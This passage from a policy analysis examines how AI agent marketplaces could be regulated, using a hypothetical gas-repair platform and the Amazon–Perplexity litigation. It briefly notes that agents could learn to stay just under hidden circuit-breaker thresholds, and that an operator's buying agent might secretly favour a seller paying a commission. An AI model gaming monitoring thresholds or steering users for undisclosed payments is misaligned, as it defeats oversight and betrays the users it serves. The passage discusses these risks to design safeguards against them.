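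Full logs could also expose contractors' confidential information to the operator. Tomašev and colleagues want the logs to include prompts and tool calls, but a contractor's prompt may contain the lowest price it would accept. An operator with its own repair business could use that information to underbid the contractor. One solution is for the contractor to keep the log and give the operator only its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This keeps the log private before an accident and makes any later changes detectable.

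The threshold for a circuit breaker is hard to choose. The repair marketplace has 20 accidents a year if nobody checks licences, or about 0.38 a week. If accidents happen independently, a breaker that halts gas jobs after two accidents in a week would stop trade about three times a year by chance alone. A threshold of three would reduce this to about once every 2.7 years, but the operator would have to wait for a third accident before acting. Earlier signs, such as complaints about a smell of gas, would make a better trigger.

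Pauses are more useful when agents react to one another quickly. Reid and colleagues imagine a market where one seller cuts its price and thousands of buyers' agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents move to the next seller, and the cycle repeats. A short compulsory delay before each switch would slow this cycle. On the repair marketplace, however, a delay could endanger someone reporting a gas leak, so emergency jobs would need an exception.

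Tomašev and colleagues would start with smaller measures, such as limiting how often the fastest agents can act, and halt all non-essential activity only if those fail. They also want to hide the exact thresholds, because agents could learn to stay just below them. Reid and colleagues make the same point about breakers that protect shared resources. But secrecy conflicts with the idea that participants should know the rules, and the enforcement that reduced collusion in the Cournot experiment used public rules. A sensible compromise would be to publish what the breaker measures and what happens when it triggers, but give the exact thresholds only to a regulator.

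Tomašev and colleagues propose reporting incidents through shared databases of accidents and security flaws, open only to vetted people and approved monitoring systems so that attackers can't use them as a guide. Bouzoukas focuses on users, proposing that a marketplace should remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify everyone affected. It should also publish the share of its extensions that have verified publishers and clear descriptions of their access, and how long it typically takes to disable a bad one.

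The repair marketplace could publish the share of its gas contractors who have a verified licence and how long it takes to suspend those who don't. An independent reviewer would have to sample the records behind these figures, as Bouzoukas recommends, because an operator can easily manipulate an average. An operator that looks hard for accidents will also find more of them and appear less safe, so regulators should punish operators more severely for hiding accidents than for reporting many.

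### Rule changes, insurance and bonds

Operators could be required to file rule changes with a regulator. This idea comes from exchanges and electricity markets, where approval can take months, and neither Tomašev and colleagues nor Bouzoukas proposes it. An agent marketplace may change its matching rules every week, so prior approval for every change would be too slow. Prior approval makes more sense for rules that decide who does dangerous work. For other changes, the operator could file the new rule on the day it takes effect. The operator should always be able to fix an urgent danger first and file afterwards.

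Insurance gives an operator with little money a reason to take precautions. Suppose the law makes the repair marketplace liable for every accident and requires it to insure the full amount. An insurer would expect to pay €800,000 a year if nobody checks licences and €200,000 if the operator does. The check costs €100,000, so the operator saves money if the insurer cuts the premium by even a fifth of the €600,000 it expects to save. This works only if the insurer can verify that the operator does the check.

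Tomašev and colleagues support insurance for this reason, and would tie premiums to the risk of an agent's tasks. They admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance. An insurer with no accident data may charge a very high price or refuse cover, and a duty to insure would then keep new marketplaces from opening.

They also suggest that agents should deposit a bond before accepting high-consequence tasks. The agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A bond prevents a contractor from disappearing with all its money, but may not deter it. An unlicensed contractor that deposits its entire €5,000 and loses it only after an accident still has an expected loss of just €100 on a €500 job.

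The bond works better as a penalty for something easy to verify. If the operator checks one gas job in ten at random and keeps the bond whenever the licence is missing, the contractor's expected loss rises to €500, which cancels the gain. But checking the licence before every job would be simpler where a public register exists. Random inspections with a bond make more sense for faults that a register can't show, such as careless work by a licensed contractor.

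### Fault, strict liability or a safe harbour

These duties could be enforced by fines alone, or they could also affect who pays after an accident. The main options for liability are fault-based liability (negligence), strict liability and a safe harbour, which protects an operator from liability if it carried out a list of duties written in advance.

The table applies each rule to the repair marketplace. It assumes that contractors can't pay anything, that courts would consider the missing licence check careless, and that the operator chooses whatever is cheapest for itself. It leaves out the cost of any other duties on the safe harbour's list.

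| Liability rule | Does the operator check licences? | Accidents per year | Annual cost to the operator | Harm it does not compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Yes | 5 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Strict | Yes | 5 | €300,000 | None |
| Safe harbour that requires the check | Yes | 5 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Safe harbour that omits the check | No | 20 | €0 | €800,000 |

A safe harbour therefore depends on the regulator listing the right precautions. It gives the same result as fault-based liability if the list includes the licence check, but otherwise an operator can keep perfect logs of 20 explosions a year and owe nothing. This is a serious weakness for agent platforms, because the most dangerous rules may be ones that nobody has thought to list.

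Operators still have a reasonable case for some protection. A judge who knows how an accident happened may find it obvious that the operator should have prevented it, and a small marketplace can follow a published list much more easily than it can predict what a court will consider careless. One compromise is to presume that an operator took reasonable care if it followed the list, but let a victim rebut this by showing that the operator's own records revealed the danger. That would give the operator certainty about known risks without giving it a reason to ignore new ones.

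Someone would also have to certify that the operator followed the list. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to do this. Auditors who compete for operators' fees have a reason to be lenient, unless they also lose money when a platform they approved causes harm. Insurers already lose money in that case, because they pay the claims.

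Strict liability helps victims most, and it gives the operator a reason to look for dangers that no regulator or court has noticed. It also makes the operator pay for accidents that it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost. This is easier to justify for gas work, where injuries are severe and insurance can spread the cost, than for second-hand phones. Under the earlier assumptions, bearing one sixth of the loss is enough to give the operator a reason to check licences.

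### Where to set a size threshold

Small platforms lack the resources to meet every proposed duty. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure duties to depend on size, while Bouzoukas argues that small marketplaces can manage basic safeguards such as verified publishers, activity records and a way to disable an extension quickly.

The right threshold depends on the danger as well as the size. The licence check prevents an average of €1,500 of harm per buyer each year, so if it costs a smaller marketplace the same €100,000, it is worthwhile with at least 67 buyers. On a site for second-hand books, a check with the same cost might save each buyer only €2 a year and would need 50,000 buyers to be worthwhile. A single threshold based on the number of users would be far too high for gas repairs or far too low for books.

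A threshold also gives operators a reason to stay below it. One company could divide its repair business into ten small marketplaces, so the law should count marketplaces with the same owner as one. Dangerous trade might also move to exempt platforms. For work that legally requires a licence, having no exemption and letting small operators share a checking service would be safer. More expensive duties, such as simulation tests and an independent monitor, could apply only once a platform reaches a certain number or value of deals.

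### Four ways to assign responsibility

Suppose again that faulty gas work causes 20 accidents a year, each costing a neighbour €40,000, and that each contractor has only €5,000. The outcome depends heavily on whom the law holds responsible.

| Who is liable | Accidents per year | Compensation for victims | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 20, or 15 if it retrains the model | Full, if the developer can pay | The developer can't change the matching rule |
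| Participants only | 20 | €100,000 out of €800,000 | Contractors can't pay |
| Operator only | 5, if it has money or insurance | Full, if it has money or insurance | Contractors have less reason to take care |
| Shared | 5 | Full, if contractors must have insurance | Courts have to divide responsibility |

If only the developer is liable, retraining the model becomes worthwhile for it once enough marketplaces use the model. But 15 accidents remain even after retraining, and the operator has no financial reason to prevent them. The developer could refuse to let agents that run on its model trade on marketplaces that don't check licences. That would regulate operators indirectly, and it would fail if rival developers let their agents keep trading there.

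If only participants are liable, an unlicensed contractor still gains by taking the job. The row assumes that buyers owe nothing, because the operator's rule determined which contractor they got. The law could instead make buyers pay whatever their contractor can't. Preventing 15 accidents would then save the 400 buyers an average of about €1,310 each, so it would be worth spending €1,000 each to check licences if they could cancel before work began. Their checks would prevent as many accidents as the operator's check, at four times the cost.

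Making only the operator liable gets the licences checked, but a contractor who never pays for accidents has less reason to tighten pipes properly, so there may be more than five accidents. The developer also has no reason to fix a model that makes false claims about its owner's qualifications. An operator with few assets and no insurance may still skip the check.

Under shared responsibility, each party would pay for harm it could reasonably have prevented. The operator would pay if it failed to check licences, the developer if a defect in its model contributed, the buyer if they hid a known fault in the boiler, and the contractor if their work was careless. If the operator also had to require €40,000 of insurance from every gas contractor, victims of the five remaining accidents would receive full compensation, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless contractors more.

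The drawback is the cost of working out who did what. The parties can agree in advance how to divide liability, but PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that these contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. Joint and several liability would spare victims most of the work of establishing who did what, and good logs would make it cheaper for the parties at fault to settle their shares afterwards.

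### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

Every duty to check or exclude agents gives the operator more power over them. An operator may compete with the companies whose agents it checks, and could use safety as an excuse to keep them out. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it can be to separate concern for safety from the wish to block a competitor.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome in Amazon's store, but Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was putting customers' data at risk and interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security. The letter also objected that Comet did not offer customers the option to add products to existing deliveries,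 which has little to do with safety.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both laws, and she barred the company's agents from Amazon's systems.

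The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The federal law covers anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as FindLaw reports, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges' view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

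The ruling does not give agents a right to enter any marketplace. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended on how Comet works, so a developer whose agent contacts Amazon directly from the developer's servers might lose. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, which can be an effective remedy. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public data from LinkedIn's site, but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban for breach of its user agreement.

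Amazon soon relied on its terms. On 20 September, it began to block Meta's agent Muse, and the next day it filed a new complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with customers.

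A legal duty to exclude unsafe agents would strengthen Amazon's position in a dispute like this, because it could say that the law required the block. The duty should therefore come with limits. An operator should publish its safety conditions, apply them to its own agents, and give reasons that an independent body can review. It should also choose the narrowest effective restriction. For example, if a contractor's agent has no gas licence, the marketplace can reject its gas bids and still let it bid for painting jobs.

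On these terms, Amazon could reasonably require shopping agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, but it could not exclude an agent for ignoring personalised recommendations. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or even a group of agents, could take control of the central systems that enforce a market's rules. Independent review would help guard against that too, as long as the operator does not choose the reviewers.

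Users also need protection from the operator, especially if it supplies their agents. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450 but chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act only for the benefit of the person it represents. An AI agent owes no such duty itself, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

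Safety duties could make this easier to hide. An operator might say it chose the €450 contractor because it had vetted that contractor more thoroughly, when the real reason was a higher commission. To prevent this, a rule could require the operator's buying agent to show the householder the cheapest offer that passed the safety checks, explain why it chose another, and disclose any payment from the winner. An auditor could check the explanation against the log. If both contractors had passed the same checks, safety could not be the reason for the extra €25.
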